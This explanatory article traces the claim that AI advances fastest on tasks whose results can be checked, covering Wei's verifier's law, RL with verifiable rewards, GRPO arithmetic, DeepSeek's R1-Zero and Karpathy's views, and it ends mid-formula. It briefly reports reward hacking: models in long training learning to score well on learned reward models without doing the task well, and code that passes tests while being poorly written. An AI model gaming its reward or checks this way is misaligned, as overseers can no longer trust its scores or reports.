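# The claim that AI progresses fastest where its work can be checked: its versions and its history

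## How does checking an answer train a model?

The verifiability claim, a common view among AI researchers, is that how easily and reliably someone can check a task's results determines how soon AI masters the task. Its best-known statement is the "verifier's law" that the researcher Jason Wei published in July 2025, though parts of the idea are much older. The claim is popular now because of a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in which an automatic check on the model's answers provides the training signal.

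A task here is any piece of work whose result can be right or wrong, or better or worse, and a solution is a proposed result. A verifier, or check, is any procedure for judging whether, or to what extent, a solution is right. A teacher with a marking key is a verifier, and so is a program that tests other programs.

Some problems take less effort to check than to solve, a difference called asymmetry of verification. Sudoku is the usual example. The solver gets a nine-by-nine grid with a few digits filled in and must complete it so that every row, column and three-by-three box holds each digit from 1 to 9 once. That can mean trying a digit, following the consequences for twenty moves, hitting a contradiction and backing up. Checking a finished grid means reading those 27 groups of nine digits and confirming that the original digits are unchanged. A program can do this in a dozen lines, without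 any method for solving a Sudoku.

The gap between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it varies a lot by task. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measured it on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to confirm. One question is to name a 1992 video game that meets several obscure conditions about the other games in its series. The model GLM-4.5 made about 75 calls to its search tool to find an answer and 18 to check one. On GAIA, an easier set, it made 17 and 11. The checker was the same model with different instructions, so it produced a confidence score that did not guarantee the answer was correct.

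Since the 1970s, computer scientists have known a quick randomised way to check the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers). They multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers and see whether the results agree. Zeng and colleagues are therefore not quite right to offer matrix multiplication as a task where checking takes about as much work as solving. How much easier a task seems to check than to solve depends partly on whether anyone has thought of a clever check for it.

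### P versus NP

In theoretical computer science, the P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems for which some algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, but nobody has settled whether everything in NP is also in P. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed 300 takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair, but nobody knows a way of finding them that is much faster than trying every group. A fast method for any one of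 tens of thousands of problems, including this one and Sudoku on grids of any size, would yield a fast method for all of them. The P versus NP problem was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ.

AI has settled a relative of the problem. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. Both proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The conjecture is about the permanent of an n-by-n matrix, which is computed by picking one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every such choice. The determinant, familiar from school algebra, is the same sum with some plus signs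 changed to minus, and it has a short recipe made of additions and multiplications, while the permanent does not. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof shows any such recipe for the permanent needs at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3) operations, which eventually outgrows every polynomial.

This does not resolve P versus NP, because recipes of additions and multiplications may be much weaker than computer programs in general, and a limit on those recipes need not apply to all programs. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% on the news. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime, from people or machines, while Aaronson wrote a day later, as Basu and Sabin report, that he felt one was not far off.

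Settling whether P equals NP would tell us little about trained models. In this theory, an algorithm counts as solving a problem only if it is fast on every input, even the hardest, and "fast" refers only to how running time grows as inputs get larger. A model has to do well only on the inputs people actually give it. So P could differ from NP even if neural networks handled every case anyone cares about, and P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run. Fortnow makes both points, and discusses a related example from the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula can be made true takes, at worst, time exponential in the number of its variables. Although the result was startling in theory, Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version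 of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers in everyday use.

A second mismatch is that P versus NP is about whether a fast algorithm exists, while the verifiability claim is about whether training will find a good enough one with the available data and computing power. Assessing that claim requires looking at how training works.

### From predicting text to practising

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by picking a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

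In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in passages from a very large collection of text. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Nothing in this stage checks whether the text is true, so the model is trained to predict a wrong proof on a web forum just as it is a right one. It still learns a great deal, including how worked solutions to mathematics problems tend to go.

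Reinforcement learning (RL) uses scores where pretraining uses examples. The system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and the training procedure changes it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a model answer for it to copy, so the quality of human examples no longer sets a ceiling, at least in principle. The scores have to come from somewhere, though. In the version that first became standard for chatbots they come from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model with a verification function, a fixed program that tests whether an answer is correct, and named the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Training then tries to maximise the average of

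v(x, y) − β · KL

where v(x, y) is the check's score for answer y to problem x, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen reference copy, and β sets how heavily the drift counts against it.

### One step of training

A model draws its tokens at random, so it can try the same mathematics problem eight times and write eight different solutions. The check compares each final answer with the known answer and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two attempts pass, the mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean, so the two passes each get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the six failures each get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

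The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make each token in the two passing attempts slightly more probable in its context, and each token in the six failures slightly less probable. Each pass counts three times as much as each failure, but there are three times as many failures, so the advantages sum to zero. The procedure also limits how much any token's probability can change in one update, so that a lucky guess doesn't have too much influence. It then moves on to the next problem.

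Subtracting the mean has the effect that a success counts for more when successes are rare:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean score | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

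The check is a crude signal because it returns one number for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a passing solution as much as the step that solved the problem. Repetition corrects for this. Over many attempts, pointless detours appear in failures about as often as in passes, so their effects on the model roughly cancel. Useful steps appear mostly in passes, so training reinforces them overall.

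The most popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the spread in the last column, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, as the worked example does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that under either method, the spread determines how strongly a problem changes the model. The change is largest when half the attempts succeed, and it is zero when they all succeed or all fail.

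The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for the verifiability claim. If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing if all eight pass, because every advantage is again 0. So even a perfect check is useless on a problem that the model never solves. With a pass rate of 1 in 100, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 92% of the time. Even the groups that do contain one give a poor signal because, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out, the whole update then depends on one or two attempts that happened to succeed. One common remedy is to discard groups with identical results and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This saves computing time on the update but doesn't help with problems that are too hard for the model.

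A model can later learn to solve problems that it fails on every attempt at first. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) tracked a small 1.5-billion-parameter model as it trained on the harder problems in a school mathematics set, making eight attempts at a time on each. The number of problems giving a usable signal rose early in training, as the model began to solve some that it had always failed, and fell later as it came to solve them every time. Eight failures on a problem teach the model nothing, so the first pass must have come from luck or from practice on other problems. The first successes in the set have to come from pretraining, which is one reason researchers dispute whether RLVR adds ability or brings out what is already there.

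### The public demonstration

The first prominent model trained in roughly this way was OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), says that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use that chain productively. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little else about the training, and that observers suspected human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning had played a part.

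In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes an experiment called R1-Zero. The experiment applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without the usual intermediate stage of imitating worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

The reward was a simple rule with two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. In competition programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. The model earned the format reward by placing its reasoning between a pair of marker tags. The quality of the reasoning was not itself rewarded. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this stage because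 it had found that a model in long training learns to score well on them without doing the task well.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. These figures come from the later version of the paper, which matches the peer-reviewed article *Nature* published in September 2025. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint of January 2025 gave 71.0% for a single attempt.

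The headline numbers make the check's contribution look slightly clearer than it is. Scores jumped at around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so part of the gain came from the longer limit. Answers also grew longer throughout training, which DeepSeek took as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* traces some of that growth to a bias in the training formula. Still, a rise of 62 percentage points with no worked solutions to imitate was striking, and other groups could build on the method.

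R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed languages in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered. For R1, the model meant for people to use, DeepSeek added human-style examples and reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used rewards based on human preference only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them risked the same gaming of the score. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps on rule-checked answers, which suggests that rule-based rewards are harder to game, but DeepSeek never ran a controlled comparison of the two kinds of reward.

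The method is now routine. By December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) the de facto new major stage in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

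## What does the verifier's law say?

*Key Ideas in AI in 2025* (Kim, 2025) records that Jason Wei helped create o1 and the Deep Research tool at OpenAI and later moved to Meta. He therefore had first-hand experience of reinforcement learning on checked answers when he published his blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, on 15 July 2025.

Wei states the law in two sentences. The first is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". The second is that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify".

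The first claim, the proportionality version, is about how easy it is to train AI on a task, and it covers tasks at every level of checkability. Someone who accepts it should expect a task with a slow, unreliable check to take more effort than one with a quick, reliable check, but needn't believe that AI will ever master either. The second claim, the sufficiency version, is that AI will eventually solve all tasks that are easy to check, by whatever method.

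Either sentence of the law could be true without the other. If AI eventually solves every easily checked task but learns the hard-to-check ones with just as little effort, from reading or from practice on something else, then the second sentence is true and the first is false. The first could also be true without the second if better checks always make training easier, but a few solvable, easily checked problems need an idea that no model ever finds. This could easily happen, since a model learns nothing from a problem that it always fails.

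Wei gives no unit for verifiability or for ease of training, so "proportional" can't mean much more than "rises with". He also doesn't explain "possible to solve". If he means possible for AI, his second sentence is close to a tautology. If he means only that a solution exists, the claim is extremely bold, because it implies that AI will break the encryption that protects internet traffic. He presumably means something in between.

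### Three kinds of task

Wei sorts tasks by how long they take to check compared with how long they take to solve. Sudoku and crosswords are much easier to check than to solve. So is BrowseComp, where finding an answer can mean browsing hundreds of websites, but confirming it takes a few direct searches. Zeng and colleagues counted tool calls and also found that solving takes more than checking, but the ratio was about four to one, smaller than Wei's description suggests.

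His remaining example in this group is the code behind a website like Instagram. He says a team of engineers needs years to write it, while any layperson can quickly tell whether the site is working. This is only partly right, because a layperson can see that the photos load and the buttons respond, but not whether the site leaks private messages or would fail with a hundred million users. The programmer Alperen Keles (2025) had drawn much the same distinction four months earlier in *Verifiability is the Limit*. He wrote that people check a user interface more or less by looking at it, whereas to check a server they have to prepare and send test inputs, perhaps set up some stored data, and compare the outputs with what they expected. He suggested that this was why language models seemed better at interfaces than at servers, though his evidence was only anecdotal.

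Wei's main example of a task that takes about as long to check as to do is adding two 900-digit numbers. No check can be much faster, because reading the digits takes about as long as adding them. He also gives the example of some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing your own.

The addition example also shows that asymmetry and verifiability are different things. A computer can check a 900-digit sum almost instantly, so the task is highly verifiable even though checking the sum saves no work over computing it. The law is about how good the check is and how little effort it takes, and none of the five properties that Wei lists for a verifiable task concerns the effort of solving it. Asymmetry still matters because, where it is large, an easy check gives access to answers that people would struggle to find themselves.

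Finally, some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and Wei cites Brandolini's law, the maxim that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. Many scientific hypotheses are also easier to propose than to test. Wei gives the example of a diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", and it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

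Wei compares checking with solving for Sudoku but with *proposing* for the diet, and he doesn't mention the change. Thinking of a diet takes seconds, but finding a healthy one would presumably take the same years of trials as checking one. So his third group contains tasks where guesses are easy to make but hard to check, which is a problem for a training method that depends on checking very large numbers of them.

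### Work done beforehand

People can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, which Wei calls one of the most important points about the asymmetry. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but with enough test cases a computer can check it quickly, which is how the programming-exercise site LeetCode works. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones will settle many answers, but someone still has to look up an obscure name.

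Somebody has to write an answer key or a set of test cases, but only once, and training can then use it millions of times. An answer key exists only for problems that somebody has already solved, so it can support practice but can't confirm a discovery. But test cases can sometimes check a program that nobody has yet written, such as one that must run faster than any existing version.

This makes the law harder to state precisely. If verifiability depends partly on how much effort someone has put into building a check, a task that AI finds hard today may be one that nobody has built a check for yet.

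### The reason and the prediction

Wei argues for the law from the history of deep learning, in which, he says, people could optimise virtually anything they could measure. He equates the ability to check solutions with the ability to build a reinforcement learning environment, where a model practises and receives scores. A good check allows many gradient steps (small adjustments to the model's parameters), with a lot of signal in each. He thinks speed of iteration is also why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

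If a person had needed one minute to check each of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training, the checking would have taken ten years of nonstop work. A single round of checks on a diet would take years.

This is a good argument for the first sentence of the law. It supports the second less well, because a fast check guarantees many steps but not that any of them contains a success. A check that scores the less bad failures higher would help. This ability to rank solutions is the last of Wei's five properties. The other four are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and that the check is fast, can run on many solutions at once and closely tracks their quality.

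His one prediction with a date is based on those five properties. He believes that any solvable problem with all five will be solved "in the next few years", which from July 2025 means by about 2028. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1, the kind of problem that Google's guess-and-check system AlphaEvolve works on. The prediction is narrower than the law's second sentence, which requires only that a task be easy to check, but its deadline makes it much easier to tell whether he was right.

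He also points out that work like AlphaEvolve's aims only to solve the scientific problem at hand, even if the system learns nothing it can use elsewhere. Normally researchers test a model on problems it wasn't trained on, to see whether it has learned something general. "Solving a task" can therefore mean acquiring a skill or finding a single answer, and the law covers both without distinguishing them.

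Copies of Wei's post differ on the name of the law. Wei's own site used "verifier's law" in late May 2026. The July 2025 text that Harry Wong copied and translated into Chinese also uses that name, as does Wei's announcement on X, which the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reproduced. The blogger NOTA6 (2026) reposted the text in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (roughly, "Whatever is easy to verify, AI will do"). That copy uses "verifier's rule" throughout, although NOTA6's own introduction gives the title with "law".

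The same copy contains an extra passage on P versus NP, and it is unclear whether Wei wrote it. According to this passage, the rule does not cover how long AI would take to solve a problem. That fits the second sentence of the law, which has no deadline, and makes the prediction about the next few years a separate claim. The passage also extends the rule to physical tasks, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction, if people build systems to measure the results quickly and at scale.

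### Who said it first?

Wei supplied the name, the list of properties and the claim of proportionality. Most of the rest was already in circulation.

Soon after o1's release in September 2024, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described a "generator verifier gap" in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He said that for some problems, recognising a correct solution is much easier than producing one. He put all problems on a spectrum, with Sudoku at one end and naming the capital of Bhutan at the other, since someone who doesn't know the capital, as Brown didn't, would find an answer as hard to check as to produce. With an atlas the check takes seconds, which is Wei's point about preparation. Brown was explaining why a model benefits from thinking for longer before it answers, and he drew no conclusion about which tasks are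 easiest to train. When the interviewer asked whether the same method works all along the spectrum, his colleague Hunter Lightman answered that releasing o1 would help to show what it was good and bad at.

In November 2024 the consultant John D. Cook pointed out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable AI can still be useful if its answers are easy enough to check. In one of his mathematical examples, some optimisation methods produce a certificate along with the answer, so that a phone can confirm a result that took a powerful computer to find. He also noted that showing that a problem has no solution is usually harder than showing that it has one, because it is difficult to know when you have looked hard enough. Cook discusses using AI but not training it.

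Keles came closest to stating Wei's law before Wei did. In a post of 9 March 2025, evidently the one Wei recommends at the end of his own, Keles wrote that he now believed, tentatively, that language models could succeed in every domain with a "perfect oracle", meaning feedback that gives a correct-or-incorrect verdict every time. This is nearly the same as the second sentence of Wei's law, which appeared four months later. Keles had long doubted that language models would become good programmers, but their success in competitive programming changed his mind.

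He drew a much gloomier conclusion from it than Wei, who saw how much work could still be checked. He argued that virtually no useful area of software has a perfect oracle, since these exist almost only in games and programming contests. He didn't count even theorem provers, the programs that check formal proofs, because they don't show halfway through a proof whether you are on a good path. Developers can have a model write code, but somebody still has to confirm that the result, including any tests the model wrote, matches what they wanted. Adding more AI agents doesn't remove that job.

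So Keles was the first to publish a version of the sufficiency claim, and Brown was the first to publicly apply the gap to o1. Brown and Wei both worked on o1 at OpenAI, so we can't tell from the dates of their public statements which of them had the idea first.

### Is checking easier in general?

People often shorten this to "verification is easier than generation". The AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputed that slogan in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), well before Wei's post. He argued that the intuition comes from thinking about P versus NP, and NP contains only problems with easily checked solutions. In his view, it supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving *when checking is easy*. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no method can decide for every possible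 program whether it stops.

Several replies in the thread dispute the example. One points out that "generate" has changed its meaning, from finding a solution to a given problem to making up a problem whose solution you already know. Another points out that the person checking needn't accept every program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, they can ask for a simpler one or for a proof that it stops. One commenter offered a neater example, in which multiplying two large primes is easy while confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard. But this confirmation also becomes easy if whoever made the number supplies the two primes.

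A more technical reply defends the intuition by arguing that checking never needs to be harder than solving. If some method can answer a yes-or-no question, a checker can ignore whatever proof it receives and run the method itself. This is correct, but it depends on the question having a single right answer. Writing a good essay yourself, for example, doesn't tell you whether someone else's essay is good.

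Wentworth's better argument concerns checks that must handle anything they might receive, including work designed to fool them. He said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. A commenter attributed this to the attacker's advantage, since an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. The commenter added that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, because that person can demonstrate the attack. This is true and useful, but as another commenter observed, confirming individual flaws never establishes that none are left.

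In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth wrote that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. When someone asked about P versus NP, he replied that most real problems lie outside NP. He said he couldn't write down a test for which fridge best serves his long-term values, and if an AI gave him a proof that one of them did, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. If he hired a contractor to write code, specifying exactly what he wanted in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code.

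One commenter who researched household goods had the opposite experience, mostly finding clever design he hadn't appreciated. Nobody in the exchange had counted how often each outcome occurred. Wentworth thought his claim was very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of resources. He was arguing against the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who he thought was too confident that people could hand safety research to AI and check the results. The reply *this is not a good characterization of Paul's views* denies that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and gives hiring as an example of where he thinks it is hard.

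Wei concedes most of Wentworth's objection by including his third group. He never says that checking is easier in general, and his law would still hold if easily checked tasks were rare, though it would apply to less of the world's work. The objection is stronger against his first group, because a check can look easy and miss what matters, as when a layperson tries out Instagram.

It also shows a difference that Wei's grouping by time leaves out. The bison diet is expensive to check, but everyone knows roughly what a trial would involve. Wentworth can't say what a correct check of the fridge would be, however much money was available. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A commenter there expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the other hard-to-verify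 kinds.

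## Why did the limit of automation move from specifying to verifying?

Getting a computer to do a job used to mean writing down, step by step, how to do it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, argues that this is no longer necessary for many jobs, and that being able to check the result now matters more. His version of the verifiability claim is about which jobs computers will take over, whereas Wei's law is about how easily AI can be trained on a task.

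Karpathy set out the first part of the argument in *Software 2.0* (2017). Software 1.0 is ordinary code, in which a programmer writes every instruction. In Software 2.0, the programmer supplies an untrained neural network and a goal, such as matching a set of labelled examples or winning at Go. Each setting of the network's parameters is a different program, and training searches this enormous set of programs for one that meets the goal.

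Karpathy wrote that for a large share of real problems, collecting the data is much easier than writing the program. Almost anyone can label photographs of cats for a network to learn from, for example, even though nobody can write rules for which arrangements of pixels make up a cat.

He expected Software 2.0 to spread wherever the algorithm is hard to design by hand and "repeated evaluation is possible and cheap". This prediction is close to the sufficiency version of the verifiability claim and predates Keles's post on language models by about seven years. It covers only tasks that programmers can't easily handle themselves, which excludes tasks like adding a column of figures, where the result is easy to check but a neural network is unnecessary.

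### The 2025 version

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy argues that someone in the 1980s forecasting how computers would affect jobs should have looked at specifiability, meaning how far a task can be written down in advance as explicit rules. Hand-written software easily automates highly specifiable tasks, such as typing, bookkeeping and calculating by hand. For today's AI, he thinks the most predictive feature is verifiability, because learned software easily automates what people can verify.

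He reasons that a system can practise a task if it can restart the task, attempt it many times and receive an automatic score for each attempt.

Without such a check, a model can improve at a task only through generalisation or imitation. In generalisation, a skill learned on some tasks carries over to others. A model trained on mathematics and code might also become better at planning a product launch, but its developers can only keep their "fingers crossed", as Karpathy puts it. He considers imitation of human examples a weaker method. A model trained to copy old launch plans gets no information about which ones worked.

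Karpathy uses this to explain why AI's abilities are so uneven, or "jagged". AI improves quickly at mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers, perhaps beyond the best experts. It lags at creative and strategic work, and at tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. His argument is mostly the ordering version of the claim, but it is partly the proportionality version, since he also says that more verifiable tasks are easier to automate. He doesn't say that AI can't learn less verifiable tasks.

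The line between verification and imitation is less clear than the post suggests. One of the post's examples of an objective is classification accuracy, which usually means agreement with labels that people supplied. Pretraining also has an easy, automatic check, which is to compare the model's prediction with the next word in the text. A model trained on essays is therefore practising a perfectly verifiable task, but that task is predicting essays, whereas people want the model to write good ones.

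The same problem affects one of the post's examples of a verifiable task, the time people spend watching videos. It is verifiable only in the sense that a video service can measure it to the second and train a system to increase it. Whether viewers are glad they watched is much harder to measure.

### What economists had already found

Economists had described the first half of Karpathy's contrast more than twenty years earlier. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task "routine" if machines could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their first example was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. By the late twentieth century, computers had taken over much of the calculating and record-keeping done by bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators.

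Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. Most adults find these easy, but nobody could write down the rules for them. The economists took the explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A person cannot get a driver's skill, for instance, from studying the theory of the motor car.

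Autor and colleagues tested their account by combining official descriptions of each occupation with US census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more work that needed problem-solving or complex communication. The change happened mainly in the industries that were computerising fastest. It was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread, and it sped up in each later decade. Their model could explain about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

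This is decent evidence that specifiability predicted what earlier computers would automate, although it comes from comparing industries rather than from an experiment. Karpathy's post includes no comparable data for verifiability.

The paper describes the need for explicit instructions as a binding constraint only "at present", and a footnote mentions neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part. Neural networks avoided Polanyi's problem because people can often recognise a correct result without being able to say how they would produce it. Someone who can't explain how they read a badly written 7 can still label it as a 7, and a network can learn from thousands of such labels. The trained network is still a set of exact instructions for a computer, but no person had to write them.

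People could also make a task easier to specify by changing its surroundings. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's 1960 observation that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. A robot can fit a windshield on an assembly line because every car arrives in the same position. Wei's point about answer keys and test cases is similar, but preparing those makes a task easier to check rather than to specify.

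### Four kinds of task

Specifiability and verifiability are separate properties, so a task can have either, both or neither:

| | Results are easy to check | Results are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps are easy to specify** | Bookkeeping | Choosing job applicants by a fixed points formula |
| **Steps are hard to specify** | Proving theorems | Business strategy |

In bookkeeping, rules determine how to record most transactions. Double-entry bookkeeping also provides a check, because bookkeepers record every amount twice and the two totals must agree. Computers could do this work decades ago without machine learning. But some parts of the job, such as deciding whether a particular restaurant bill was a business expense, belong elsewhere in the table. No simple rule settles that question, and the totals still agree if the bill is recorded in the wrong account.

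There is a recipe for finding any proof that exists: a computer could list every possible string of symbols in order of length and test whether each one is a proof. For an interesting theorem, this would take far too long, and nobody can write down a practical recipe for having the right idea. But checking a proof is easy once someone has written it in a language such as Lean, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The move from specifying to verifying matters most for tasks like this.

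Business strategy is hard both to specify and to verify. There are no reliable rules for choosing a strategy, and the results take years to appear. Even then, the company can't go back and try a different strategy under the same conditions, so it is hard to tell whether a success came from a good decision, a weak competitor or a growing economy.

A computer can apply the points formula, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is hard to tell whether the formula picked the best people, partly because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Ordinary software could automate the procedure anyway, because programmers writing code by hand needed only the rules, not a way to check whether the results were good.

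So the old limit didn't disappear. Computers can still do the tasks in the top row, and they can now do many of those in the bottom left as well. On Karpathy's account, business strategy is still the hardest of the four to automate, because developers would have to rely on generalisation or imitation.

### "Verifiable" plus "labs care"

Karpathy revised his explanation of why AI's abilities are so uneven when he spoke at AI Ascent, a meeting of founders and researchers held in San Francisco on 20 April 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). In the transcript he posted in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he asks how a leading model can restructure a 100,000-line program and yet tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash because it is only 50 metres away.

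Verifiability alone doesn't explain this, because the car-wash question has an obvious right answer. In his other example, models were famously bad at counting the letters in "strawberry", even though a single line of code can check the count. He therefore proposed in the talk that ability depends on some combination of "verifiable" plus "labs care". AI companies build more training environments for lucrative work, such as programming, and leave out many less lucrative tasks that can also be checked.

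Karpathy's example was chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and many people took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy said that OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining data, though his source was something he had seen on the internet. If he is right, the example shows how a lab's choices affect what a model can do, but it is a poor example of verifiability. Although chess is easy to check, the model improved by predicting recorded games, not by playing games and receiving scores.

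A better example from the same talk is code quality. Karpathy complained that the code models write often works but is bloated, repetitive and badly organised. When he asked models to keep simplifying a small program for training a language model, they couldn't. He suspected that training included no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Programming is usually counted as a verifiable task, but it is easier to check whether code passes tests than whether it is well written, and by his account models are much better at passing tests. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing this and said the labs just hadn't done it yet.

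He also said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. For writing, he suggested that a council of language models acting as judges would probably give something reasonable. In a less edited transcript, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he adds, to laughter, that everything is automatable, but his own version omits the remark.

The published summary also contains a formula that multiplies verifiability by three other factors, but the formula appears in neither transcript of the talk. Karpathy explains in his introduction that an AI model wrote the summary and cleaned up the transcript, so the formula is not good evidence of his view. Karpathy (2026) is more tentative in his own post on X. He says that a field's potential revenue determines what labs include in reinforcement learning, and that he is "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation.

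The change weakens Karpathy's original claim. In November 2025 he called verifiability the most predictive feature of a task, and five months later he treated it as one of two. The two are hard to separate because a lab has more reason to invest in a task if it knows how to check the results. Someone outside the big labs could try to separate them by building a training environment for a checkable task that the labs have ignored. Karpathy told founders that this should work but declined to name a promising field.

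### The price of checking

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also put checking where specification used to be. Earlier automation, they write, required people to spell out the task in detail. With AI agents, which carry out work with little step-by-step instruction, they say that a task i can be automated safely if and only if

c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B

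Here c_A(i) is the cost of having AI do the task, and w is the wage a person would be paid to do it. The cost of having a person verify the result is c_H(i), and B is the verification budget, the most the AI's user is willing to pay for that check. The condition doesn't include the cost of specifying the task, so it can hold even if that cost is infinite.

Suppose a translator charges $40 for a leaflet and an AI can translate it for $1. If a bilingual reviewer charges $10, and avoiding mistakes is worth up to $20 to the publisher, the task meets both conditions. If the leaflet is medical and a proper review costs $100, using AI is still cheap, but checking the translation costs more than the publisher will pay. Catalini and colleagues call this second situation the Runaway Risk Zone, because competition pushes firms to use the AI anyway. They compare it to thalidomide, which chemists could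 make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

In their model the cost of verification is

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

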